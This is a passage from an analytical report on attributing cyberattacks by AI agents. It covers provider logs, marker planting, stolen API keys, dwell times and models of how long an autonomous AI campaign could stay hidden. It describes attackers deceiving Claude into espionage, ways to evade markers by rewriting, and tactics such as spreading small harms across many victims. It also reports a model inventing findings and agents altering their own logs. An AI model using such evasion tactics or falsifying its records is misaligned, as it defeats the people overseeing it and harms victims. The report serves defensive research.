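Precision is the share in the table above. Coverage, the share of the profile techniques possible on the test networks that the agent used, was much lower, at 4 to 34 percent. An agent that uses ten very common techniques, all of them in a group's profile of 100, has 100 percent precision and 10 percent coverage for that group. It also has 100 percent precision for every other group whose profile includes those ten.

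If a company stops an AI intruder early, investigators can't tell its assigned role from its tradecraft, and if the intrusion goes on for longer, they get a few hints of the role mixed with the model's own habits. In all 20 runs, the agents started by scanning the network, identifying its services and guessing passwords. Their behavior began to differ by role only when they got further. Even then, in eight of the ten successful runs, the agents took over Velociraptor, a program that the defenders used to manage their own computers. Agents did this in all five roles, although none of the profiles mentions it.

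The two claims would also affect investigators differently. Agents that pass for particular groups would lead investigators to blame the wrong one. If agents all behave alike, their behavior wouldn't point to any group, and habits that reveal the model would make a false flag less convincing. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first, though that could change with agents whose instructions emphasize stealth, which Balassone and colleagues leave to future work.

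### How investigators could go wrong by default

An AI system can get a human group blamed without imitating anyone. Human attackers already leave misleading evidence by accident when they reuse published code, buy a tool, rent an attack as a service or work through a stranger's server, and an AI system that does any of these things leaves the same evidence. If investigators then look for the known group that fits the evidence best, they will always find one, even if no known group was responsible.

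AURA, the automated system built by Rani and Shukla, has to attribute an intrusion to one of the known groups on its list. Human analysts can decline to name a culprit, as Recorded Future did in the Olympic case, but they can still fail to consider the actual one. In 1998, US officials initially suspected Iraq of the Solar Sunrise intrusions into military computers, but teenagers had carried them out.

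There is no known case in which investigators blamed a state or a gang for an attack that an AI system carried out without orders. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because after such a mistake the case would appear to be solved. Hugging Face came closest in July 2026, when it assumed in all its public explanations that somebody had directed the intruder, but it did not name a group.

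A calculation with invented numbers shows how leaving out a suspect distorts the result. Suppose that, before looking at the technical evidence, investigators give state A a probability of 70 percent, state B 25 percent, and an AI system acting alone 5 percent. They then find tradecraft that matches A's published profile. They judge that such evidence would turn up in 60 percent of attacks by A, 10 percent of attacks by B, and 60 percent of attacks by the AI system, because the AI system has learned from public reports about groups like A. To get the new probabilities, they multiply each starting probability by its likelihood and divide by the sum of the three products.

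| Explanation | Before the evidence | Likelihood of the evidence | Product | After the evidence | After, if nobody considers AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.420 | 88% | 94% |
| State B | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% | 6% |
| AI system alone | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 6% | not considered |

For state A, the calculation is 0.420 / (0.420 + 0.025 + 0.030) ≈ 88%. Without the AI hypothesis, it becomes 0.420 / (0.420 + 0.025) ≈ 94%.

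The problem is larger than the difference of six percentage points suggests, because the evidence did nothing to separate A from the AI system. A was 14 times as likely as the AI system both before and after the investigators looked at the evidence. The apparent progress came only from making B less likely. The final probability of the AI hypothesis therefore depends on its starting probability. If that were 20 percent, with A and B keeping the same proportions to each other, A would end up at about 71 percent and the AI system at 24 percent. Investigators who never thought of an AI system would still arrive at 94 percent for A, and nothing in their result would show that they had left out a possibility.

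For an ordinary intrusion in 2026, even 5 percent is probably far too high an estimate of the chance that nobody ordered the attack, because very few such attacks are known. The estimate should be higher if a developer has reported losing control of a system, or if the evidence already shows that the operator was a machine.

The same calculation gives a more exact meaning to the claim that tradecraft-based attribution collapses. If B could imitate A perfectly and did so in every attack, the evidence would be as likely under B as under A. All three likelihoods would be 0.6, and A would be back at 70 percent, where it started. The evidence would be worthless. But a state that can imitate A will not always want to. If B did it in one attack out of ten, the likelihood under B would be

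0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

and A would still come out at about 86 percent. Cheap imitation weakens attribution only to the extent that attackers use it, and Balassone and colleagues measured whether a model can play a role, which says nothing about how often anyone will ask it to.

### What would separate state A from an imitator

To attribute an intrusion to a group, investigators need evidence that is more likely to come from that group than from an imitator. A match with the group's public profile is poor evidence, because an imitator can read the profile too. Code, keys and servers that the group has used but no public report mentions are better evidence. The server in the TV5Monde case was probably known only to APT28 and the people investigating it. Security companies and agencies therefore have a reason not to publish everything they know about a group, even though this makes their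 accusations harder for outsiders to check.

Turla shows that an intruder can also steal private evidence. It had the Iranians' keys and some of their servers, but it did not know where their backdoors were and had to search for them. An imitator may reveal itself by searching for something the real group already knows. The order of events can also help, if one group's servers installed a tool and another's later took it over. Investigators can see this only if they can compare many victims.

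Kaspersky exposed the Olympic forgery by checking the program's header against its startup code. The attackers had copied the header, but the startup code came from the tools they had really used. Such contradictions prove that somebody tampered with the evidence, but they don't show who did. Even a clumsy forgery is hard to interpret. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an expert said a state might stage an attack that looks like a badly made false flag, knowing that its intended audience will see through it and take it as a message.

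The same interview mentions combining intercepted communications with human sources to determine whether an attack was a false flag. An imitator has less control over this evidence than over what it leaves in the victim's network.

Finding evidence of this kind changes the probabilities much more than failing to find it. Continuing the invented example, suppose an intelligence agency would intercept an order for the attack in 30 percent of cases if A were responsible. If A were innocent, the agency would mistakenly believe in 1 percent of cases that it had intercepted such an order. Finding an order would raise the probability that A was responsible from 88 percent to more than 99 percent. Finding none would lower it only to 84 percent, and would raise the probability that the AI system acted alone from 6 percent to about 9 percent.

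Signs of a machine would not clear A either, because A may use AI agents itself, perhaps running on the same model.

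## Tracing an agent through its provider, accounts and computers

When a suspected state may itself use AI agents, more evidence from the victim's network may not settle who sent an intruder. Many agents, however, use a model that runs on a provider's computers. Everything such an agent reads passes through those computers, and the provider keeps its own record of it under a customer's account.

Chocron and colleagues argue that agents are not by nature more anonymous than humans. An agent on a hosted model may even leave more evidence than a human hacker, since no company keeps a transcript of a human hacker's work.

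Connecting the provider's records with the victim's is the main difficulty. If an agent copies a hospital's patient database, the provider has to find that session among many others in which agents read databases with permission. Chocron and colleagues think that investigators can already make this connection in a single case, using server logs, payment trails and court orders. They doubt that anyone can do so for every case once agents cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

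### GTG-1002 from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected accounts that were using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the ten-day investigation that followed. The company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The attackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002, had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

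The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A provider that examined one session at a time could have mistaken the work for an ordinary security test. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work. This limits what a provider can learn from its own logs, because a model may report a theft that did not happen, and only the victim can confirm whether one did.

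Anthropic estimated that its AI system, Claude, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It based the figure on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In a shorter summary published with the report, Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The summary first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

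The estimate leaves out work that Anthropic could not see or did not count as tactical. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built the attack software, and that building it was the hardest part (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Account records alone could hardly establish that, and the report does not give the reasons for its conclusion. Klein gave CyberScoop some of them. The group's servers and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

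A provider's records can add evidence about working hours, because Anthropic could see when people were giving the AI system work. Its other grounds for identifying a sponsor are the usual ones and have the usual weaknesses. MITRE's catalog entry is more cautious than Anthropic's attribution and describes the attackers as an espionage group with a "likely China nexus".

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' network addresses. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that other organizations therefore could not check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. Everyone else had to rely largely on Anthropic's word for both the campaign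 and its attribution.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that hosted models were the most capable and the easiest to use. Chocron and colleagues expect even malicious users to keep depending on hosted models for those reasons.

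### Accounts that belong to someone else

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) partly addresses the complaint about missing evidence by including indicators for several groups, such as network addresses and domains. It also shows how much a provider can learn about people. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing students at a university in Hunan, and knew that one group member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The victims' logs are unlikely to have contained such details. But Anthropic does not explain how it identified the students, so outsiders cannot check the link.

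Stolen API keys make accounts less reliable evidence of who is using a model. Software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. Criminals steal these keys from public code, phone apps and company networks. Anthropic notes in the same report that a stolen key also hides who is using it, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's legitimate owner.

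A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so its requests blended in with those of the real owners. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 organizations that Anthropic tracked as targets. In another case, criminals associated with the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

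In both cases, tracing the activity only as far as the account would have led investigators to another victim. Anthropic still recognized the misuse, presumably because the requests did not fit the owners' business. The key's owner may also have logs that show investigators where the key leaked.

Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested whether sessions with no shared account could be linked to one attacker. They studied a company whose agents receive malicious prompts from outside, but a provider faces a similar problem. Their method scores two sessions s and s′ as

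K(s, s′) = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing style.

The researchers gave timing no weight because it did not help on their data. A pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than an unrelated pair 82 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. That accuracy is high enough to suggest which sessions an analyst should compare, but far too low to justify banning a customer. The researchers built the test data themselves and excluded attackers who could see the scores and adapt to them.

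### Planting text for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the account behind an agent when the victim does not know the session or even the provider. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it. The agent passes the content to its model, and the provider logs it. The authority notes the time τ when the agent reads the content and asks each participating provider to search sessions active between τ − δ and τ + δ, where δ allows for delays and inaccurate clocks. The provider returns a ranked list of matching sessions or deals with the accounts itself.

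If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can contact it. An intruder in a network has to come across the content on its own, so the authority must guess which machine or file the intruder will visit next. A wrong guess produces no match, but it does not incriminate anyone.

The simplest marker is exact text, such as an invented reference code in a support message. A random code is very unlikely to appear in anyone else's session by chance. In the experiments, the search found every such marker that reached the model. Some never reached it, because agents often strip or summarize a web page before the model sees it. Visible text and file names survived this better than hidden page data.

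Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long passage the agent read can serve as the marker, even if nobody planted it, provided no other session in the window contains it. A company that knows which internal file an intruder opened, and when, could therefore ask for a search after the attack. The strings that connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's in July 2026 worked in a similar way, but the companies compared them only after they were already in contact.

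An attacker can defeat exact markers with a program that rewrites everything before the model sees it. Against such attackers, the researchers use properties of meaning, style or structure that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. Any one property is common, so the authority secretly picks k of them from a list of n. The provider runs a classifier over each active session and reports a match if the classifier finds at least m of the k properties.

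| Test, with five markers planted | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, three markers required | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Web pages, four required | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises, four required | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

In the targeted attack, the attacker knows the whole list of possible properties and rewrites each one it finds, without knowing which the authority chose. To escape, it has to remove k − m + 1 of the chosen properties, which is three of the five in the conversation test. An attacker that perfectly removed 15 of the 30 properties on that test's list would escape half the time, and it would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping.

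Removing so much can damage the agent's work. Chocron and colleagues' hacking agent solved 46 percent of its exercises without markers, 39 percent with six markers, and 17 percent when targeted rewriting was used to remove them. The exercises were 15 small challenges written for the study, and both the agent and the rewriting program ran on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B. A stronger model might remove the markers with less damage.

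The false matches are a bigger problem than the table suggests. If 100,000 sessions were active in the window, an error rate of 3.6 percent would produce about 3,600 matches with innocent customers alongside the right one. The authority could mark the agent again with a new selection. After three rounds with independent errors, the number of innocent sessions that matched every time would fall to

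100,000 × 0.036³ ≈ 5,

and the right session would match all three times in about 90 percent of cases (0.964³). The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, however, because a long session that contains many of the properties would tend to match repeatedly. The 3.6 percent itself comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

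A search takes fairly little computation because the provider examines only the sessions active at one time. In a benchmark with up to 13,000 web documents, exact search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the word fragments that models process, was about twice as fast as searching characters. Searching for meaning takes more resources because the provider has to run a classifier over every active session and briefly store the text or the model's internal activity for the classifier. No provider has yet reported trying the protocol on its real logs.

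### Whether there are logs and who may search them

The protocol assumes that an honest provider has kept the inputs. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days as the standard limit for API inputs and outputs. Both companies can keep data longer to comply with the law or deal with misuse. Otherwise, if a victim discovers an intruder after six weeks, even a provider willing to help may have already deleted the relevant records.

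Some business customers have agreements under which the provider retains none of their content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic had made 30-day retention a condition for businesses that wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a system that detects patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. OpenAI planned to start introducing the system in September. Such a signal could reveal an attack in progress, but investigators could not later search it for a sentence from a victim's files.

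Even when the logs exist, outsiders need legal authority to obtain them. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives user data to American authorities, except in emergencies. Investigators can base a warrant on the content of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first publicly known federal warrant of this kind. The suspected administrator of several child abuse sites had described some ChatGPT prompts and answers to an undercover agent. Investigators did not know who the administrator was, so they asked OpenAI for the account that had produced those exact prompts and answers, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

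Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant properly limited because the texts were distinctive enough to point to one user. Warrants for everyone who typed a common search term are constitutionally doubtful in the United States because they expose many people whom nobody suspects. Searching for an exact marker resembles the ChatGPT warrant, but a search by meaning that returned thousands of sessions would be much closer to a warrant for a common search term. Chocron and colleagues reduce this problem by having the provider run the search. The provider can then review the matches and suspend an account without showing unrelated sessions to the authority.

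A government may also need help from a provider in another country, where its warrants have no direct force. The protocol fails if that provider refuses or works with the attackers.

### Agent identifiers and customer checks

Investigators would not have to search logs if every agent carried an identifier, a credential that services could use to find out who was responsible for it. No general system of this kind existed in July 2026. Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to use the attack traffic to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. They designed their protocol to avoid registering every agent in advance, because registration would make ordinary users disclose their identity constantly to deal with rare incidents.

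Identifiers would work best when an agent causes harm by accident. If a company's price-monitoring agent overloaded a competitor's website, the competitor could use the identifier to look up the company and call it. An attacker would leave the identifier off or steal somebody else's. Websites could refuse agents without one, but that would not stop an intruder that enters through a software vulnerability.

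Customer checks apply to whoever rents the computers or opens the account. A cloud company might ask for identity documents and verify the payment method before it provides servers. An AI system acting alone has no documents of its own, so it would need a human helper or a stolen identity, and either would give investigators another lead.

Criminals were already using automation to get past identity checks in 2026. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, using commercial services to solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The group also sent people to fake verification pages, let them complete the real check, and took over the verified session. The same methods would threaten any online check, though neither example involves a cloud company.

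Verifying a customer's identity can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the application of a Modal customer who had nothing to do with the attack, so even the strictest identity check would have given investigators that customer's name.

### When there is no provider to ask

All of these methods are much less useful if the attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the attacker then needs no account. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their protocol, although attackers already use them, as in the BOSSAI campaign. Many people rent open-weight models from hosting companies, which have customer accounts and may keep logs, but investigators then have more companies to ask.

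The same gap exists if someone steals the weights of a model that its developer never released. Fingerprinting might identify the model if investigators had samples of it, and the developer might confirm the theft. But the developer would have no record of what the copy was doing.

When a model is used only inside the company that developed it, the developer may have complete logs, but there is no customer account to trace, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A victim could send a distinctive string to every company that sells access to models and get no match if those companies searched only their customers' sessions, so developers would also have to search their own tests and research. The logs may also be unreliable. Greenblatt reports that some agents in the Hugging Face case had altered parts of their own records, on a small scale.

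### Electricity, chips and buildings

Without a provider's help, investigators can still look for the computers. How easy they are to find depends on how many copies of the model are running.

Suppose one copy of an AI model needs two servers with eight processors each, and each server draws 10 kilowatts. That copy could run many agents at once, and its 20 kilowatts would not stand out in an office building. A thousand copies would need 16,000 processors and 20 megawatts. Housing them in one place would require a data center with a large grid connection, equipment deliveries and staff who know about it. Governments could look for it in sales records, electricity data and, as in the Moonlight Maze case, aerial images.

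Finding a data center does not connect it to an attack, because thousands of lawful ones look the same from outside. Investigators would still need network traffic, a witness or the contents of a machine. The physical search would probably help more if they already had a short list of suspects or knew that a particular model had been stolen.

An AI system could avoid needing a building by spreading its copies over hijacked or rented servers in many data centers, which would keep the load at each site small. The servers' owners might still notice, but API key theft suggests that they can be slow to do so. In the cases Anthropic described, attackers ran up other people's bills for weeks.

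## How long a campaign could go unattributed

A few weeks of unnoticed activity would be enough for some campaigns and far too little for others. The time before the public learns who was responsible has three parts, because the attribution lag that follows dwell time can itself be divided. A private lag lasts until some investigator works out who did it, and the investigator may then wait before publishing the name:

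time to public naming = dwell time + private attribution lag + publication delay

Anonymity protects an intruder only during the first two parts, because an intelligence agency that privately knows who the intruder is can already watch or disrupt it. Outsiders rarely see when this private identification happens, because they cannot tell whether a victim doesn't know the culprit or is only pretending not to, as Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) point out in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*.

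### How long intruders stay undiscovered

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) provides the newest large set of dwell times, from intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average. That average is not directly comparable with the medians, because a few very long cases can raise an average much more than a median.

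BRICKSTORM stays hidden for so long partly because attackers install it on network equipment that has little storage and cannot run normal security tools, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time somebody finds a year-old intrusion, the record of how it began is gone. A long dwell time therefore tends to slow attribution as well. Lin makes the same point about clues that investigators notice late.

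The overall median dwell time is a poor guide to how long an AI system trying to stay hidden could go undetected. In 14 percent of Mandiant's cases, the attackers told the victim about the intrusion, usually because they wanted a ransom. Among ransomware cases, the share was 44 percent. A system collecting passwords or computing power has no reason to reveal itself, so the espionage figure is a better comparison. Even that figure covers only human intruders who were eventually detected. Undiscovered intrusions have no recorded dwell time, and when defenders get better at finding old intrusions, the median rises even though security has improved.

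A victim may also see the damage without realizing that anyone caused it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* treats the difficulty of knowing "if an attack occurred at all" as part of the attribution problem. Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges for more than a year while Iran suspected faulty parts, incompetence or Iranian saboteurs.

### How long it takes to name someone

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University, records when someone publicly attributes an incident. Its *Attribution Tracker* measures the delay from the start of the incident, so its figures combine all three intervals. Most attributions come within the first four months, but some take 50 months or longer.

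Those figures make attribution look faster than it is for an attacker that stays silent, because EuRepoC also counts attackers' own claims of responsibility. Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp's *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* found that attribution times for attacks on European Union targets had fallen steadily since 2020, and explained part of the fall by the activity of activist hackers and ransomware gangs, who want publicity. A gang's claim often gives only its name. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counted 41 ransomware attacks in EU member states in 2025. Of these, 23 had been publicly attributed to a gang, but such attributions mostly leave out the gang's country.

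A campaign's sponsor can remain publicly unidentified long after its operator is known. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) appeared in March 2022 and publicly claims its attacks, so its name was never a secret. At first, analysts and governments took it for a group of volunteers. Its sponsor was not publicly identified until December 2025, three years and nine months after the group appeared, when the United States and its partners announced that a center set up on behalf of the Kremlin had created it.

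The database also favors solved cases. EuRepoC finds an attribution for the vast majority of its incidents, but its codebook (EuRepoC 2023) lists attribution to a state as one of the grounds for including an incident. An unattributed attack therefore has fewer ways to qualify. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* contains 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, but its size does not remove this bias. EuRepoC's *Glossary* also defines the average attribution time as starting from the year an incident began, which is too coarse for comparing lags of a few weeks.

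We can look more closely at seven cases. In 2014, malware wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures. WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files for ransom, and NotPetya destroyed data while posing as ransomware. In SolarWinds, spies hid a backdoor in updates to widely used network management software. The attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia invaded. Volt Typhoon is a Chinese group that hid in the networks of American infrastructure companies. The most recent case is the theft of $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance.

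| Case | From | To | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Malware disables computers, November 24, 2014 | FBI names North Korea, December 19, 2014 | 25 days | Attribution lag |
| WannaCry | Worm spreads, May 12, 2017 | US names North Korea, December 18, 2017 | 7 months | Attribution lag |
| NotPetya | Worm spreads, June 27, 2017 | UK and US name Russia's military, February 15, 2018 | 7½ months | Attribution lag |
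| SolarWinds, first part | Spies enter the company, September 2019 | Discovery, December 2020 | 15 months | Dwell time |
| SolarWinds, second part | Public disclosure, December 13, 2020 | US names Russia's foreign intelligence service, April 15, 2021 | 4 months | Attribution lag |
| Estonian ministries | Intrusion, November 2020 | Estonia names Russia's military intelligence, September 2024 | 46 months | All three intervals |
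| Viasat | Modems fail, February 24, 2022 | EU, UK and US name Russia, May 10, 2022 | 75 days | Attribution lag |
| Volt Typhoon | First known activity, mid-2021 | Microsoft and five governments name a Chinese state group, May 24, 2023 | About 2 years | All three intervals |
| Binance | Theft, October 29, 2026 | FBI names North Korea, October 31, 2026 | 2 days | Attribution lag |

American officials later said that Volt Typhoon had been inside some networks for at least five years, so two years is a minimum.

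Press leaks suggest that the private lag was often much shorter than the public one. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the NSA had linked WannaCry to North Korea with moderate confidence, about a month after the attack. It also reported that the CIA had confidently attributed NotPetya in November 2017, roughly three months before the public statement, and that American analysts had concluded within a month that Russia was behind the Viasat attack. In these three cases the private lag was between one and five months, and the rest of the public lag was publication delay. Estonia's long wait was partly due to the government's decision to announce the attribution together with arrest warrants.

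The Binance attribution was unusually fast, even though the thieves had a program that destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). A British financial crime specialist already suspected North Korea the day after the theft (quoted in Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI named the group TraderTraitor, which it had also blamed for robbing the exchange Bybit the year before (ABC News, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance*). Investigators had earlier thefts and money laundering to compare with this one. North Korea denies responsibility, and a group with such a record is also the one investigators would be most likely to blame by mistake.

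The table includes only solved cases, which distorts any average taken from it. Suppose that investigators eventually solve 60 of 100 campaigns, and that half of those 60 take less than four months. The median for solved cases is then four months, but the median for all 100 is the time it takes to solve 50 of them, which could be years. If investigators solved fewer than half of the campaigns, there would be no median for the full set. WannaCry itself involves an unsolved case. It spread using a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and published by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which no government has publicly identified.

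### Why higher stakes may make attribution more likely

In "Tipping the Scales" (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay gave another reason such averages mislead: most unsolved attacks are minor, and they stay unsolved largely because nobody thought them worth an expensive investigation. In his account, both sides' costs depend on how ambitious the attack is.

A more damaging attack draws a larger investigation and requires more work from the attacker. The attacker has to study an unfamiliar target, test its tools, stay inside the network longer and coordinate more people, and every step can leave a trace or go wrong. Deception that works for a small theft becomes a risk in a large operation that a single mistake can ruin. An attacker that expects to be identified and punished for an attack of that scale will hold back. Lindsay used a formal model to show how this would lead to many anonymous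 attacks on low-value targets and few on high-value ones.

The Sony case fits the argument well. The FBI's director said in January 2015 that the attackers had sometimes failed to route their connections through other computers, which exposed internet addresses that only North Korea used. The American government had the motive and the means to look for such a lapse. NotPetya fits less well. It caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate, many times more than the Sony attack, and took nine times as long to attribute in public. But Lindsay claims that victims are more likely to identify who carried out a serious attack, not that they publish the name sooner, and two cases are too few to test the claim anyway. The Shadow Brokers are harder to reconcile with the claim, because few thefts have given an intelligence agency more reason to investigate, though the NSA may know who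 they were.

Governments' attention also doesn't rise steadily with the harm an attack does. Bund and colleagues sorted attacks on EU members by intensity and found that 19.4 percent of those in the lowest category drew a public political response, compared with 25.5 percent in the next category and 33.3 percent in category 6, but attacks of middling intensity drew fewer responses. Public statements are only a rough sign of how hard anyone is investigating, but an intruder that avoids both conspicuous and catastrophic attacks may get less attention than the total damage warrants.

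An AI-run campaign could take advantage of this by spreading the harm across many victims. Lindsay's mechanism depends on the stakes as the victims see them, and each victim sees only its own intrusion. A system that needs a million dollars could take it from one bank, which would investigate, or steal a hundred dollars' worth of computing time from each of 10,000 companies, most of which would not. A human gang could do this too, but it would need more members, any of whom might give it away, while an AI system would only need more copies. By the time anyone adds up the losses, the system may already have what it needed.

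Spreading the damage over thousands of indifferent victims works better for gaining money and computing power than for other aims. A system trying to obtain the weights of one particular model, or control of one power grid, cannot spread the damage this way. The tactic also works only as long as nobody connects the intrusions, and large security companies and cloud providers can see patterns across their many customers that no single victim could.

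### A simple model of exposure

The argument that larger campaigns leave more traces can be put in numbers. Suppose a campaign consists of n operations, and each one independently exposes the author with probability p. The chance that the author is still unidentified after all of them is

(1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01, each operation has a 99 percent chance of going unattributed, but a campaign of n = 300 operations has only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300). The chance falls to about half after 69 operations.

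An exposed trace is not always useful, though. An agent may leave a server address that leads to a stranger's machine, or a habit that matches nothing in any library. Let q be the share of exposures that investigators can link to the author. The chance then becomes

(1 − pq)^n.

If only one exposure in ten can be linked, q is 0.1, and the result for 300 operations is 0.999^300, or about 74 percent. These values are invented, since nobody has measured p or q for any kind of attacker, but they show how the quantities trade off.

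| Chance that one operation leads to the author (pq) | 30 operations | 300 operations | 3,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 5% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99% | 97% | 74% |

If a campaign runs ten times as many operations, each one must be about a tenth as likely to be traced for the campaign to keep the same chance of staying hidden. AI systems make it easy to run more operations, since running more agents is cheaper than training more hackers. The extra operations help a system finish its work, but they also make it likely to be traced sooner.

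Using an AI agent could raise or lower p. An agent can follow a cleanup routine every time without getting tired or bored. But it can also expose its own logs by starting a file server in the wrong directory, as the agent in Unit 42's May 2026 session did. Speed might raise p if rapid activity sets off alarms, but it does not otherwise affect the formula, which counts operations rather than days. Speed mainly helps the attacker because the operations may be over before anyone examines the traces.

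Linkage depends mainly on what investigators can compare a trace with. A new AI system running on its own machines has no history, so q may start near zero, but it can then rise suddenly. In July 2026, Hugging Face had plenty of traces, but they led to OpenAI only when the two companies compared evidence, after an attribution lag of seven to nine days. Anthropic, which held the accounts behind GTG-1002, needed ten days to investigate that campaign. If a developer recognized its own model in someone else's logs, traces that had been useless would likewise identify the system.

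Shared habits also affect how much one exposure reveals. The formula treats the campaign as unmasked after a single linked exposure, which is true only if investigators know that the operations belong together. If every copy uses the same harness, commands and odd file names, one mistake can identify who was behind all 300 intrusions, but if the copies work in different ways, it may identify who was behind only one. A system could deliberately vary its methods, although the agents that Balassone and colleagues assigned to five different groups mostly reverted to the same methods.

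Independence is the weakest assumption. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 operations are not 300 separate chances. Take a system that has either a flaw that exposes it in 2 percent of its operations or no flaw at all, with even odds. The average p is still 0.01. But the chance of staying unidentified is

0.5 × 0.98^300 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 50%,

ten times the 5 percent that the simple model gives. Half of such systems would almost certainly be caught and the other half never would be. More generally, whenever the operations share an unknown level of risk, the simple formula understates the chance that the campaign stays hidden.

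Other kinds of dependence work against the intruder. After the first discovery, companies exchange addresses and file hashes, which makes each later operation riskier. A cautious system could respond by changing its methods or stopping for a while. The independent model includes neither effect, so its percentages should not be read as forecasts, even when p is known.

### Whether the campaign finishes first

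An AI system does not need to stay anonymous forever. It needs to reach its aim before identification leads to something that would stop it. To compare the two, the model has to include time. Suppose that a system carries out r operations a day, that its aim takes D days, and that investigators need L days to find and analyze a trace. Operations in the last L days cannot give the author away in time, so the number that matters is

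n = r × (D − L), or zero if D is less than L.

The next table assumes p = 0.01 and a delay of 30 days, roughly Mandiant's median dwell time plus two weeks of investigation.

| Time the aim takes | Pace | Operations that count | Unidentified at the end if every exposure leads to the author | If one exposure in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Any | 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Six weeks | 10 a day | 120 | 30% | 89% |
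| Three years | 10 a day | 10,650 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Three years | 1 a week | 152 | 22% | 86% |

If an aim takes only hours to achieve, attribution comes too late under almost any assumption. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) relays Binance's timeline, in which the thieves emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and made their last transfer nearly four hours after the first. The FBI attributed the theft in two days, which was fast but long after the money had gone.

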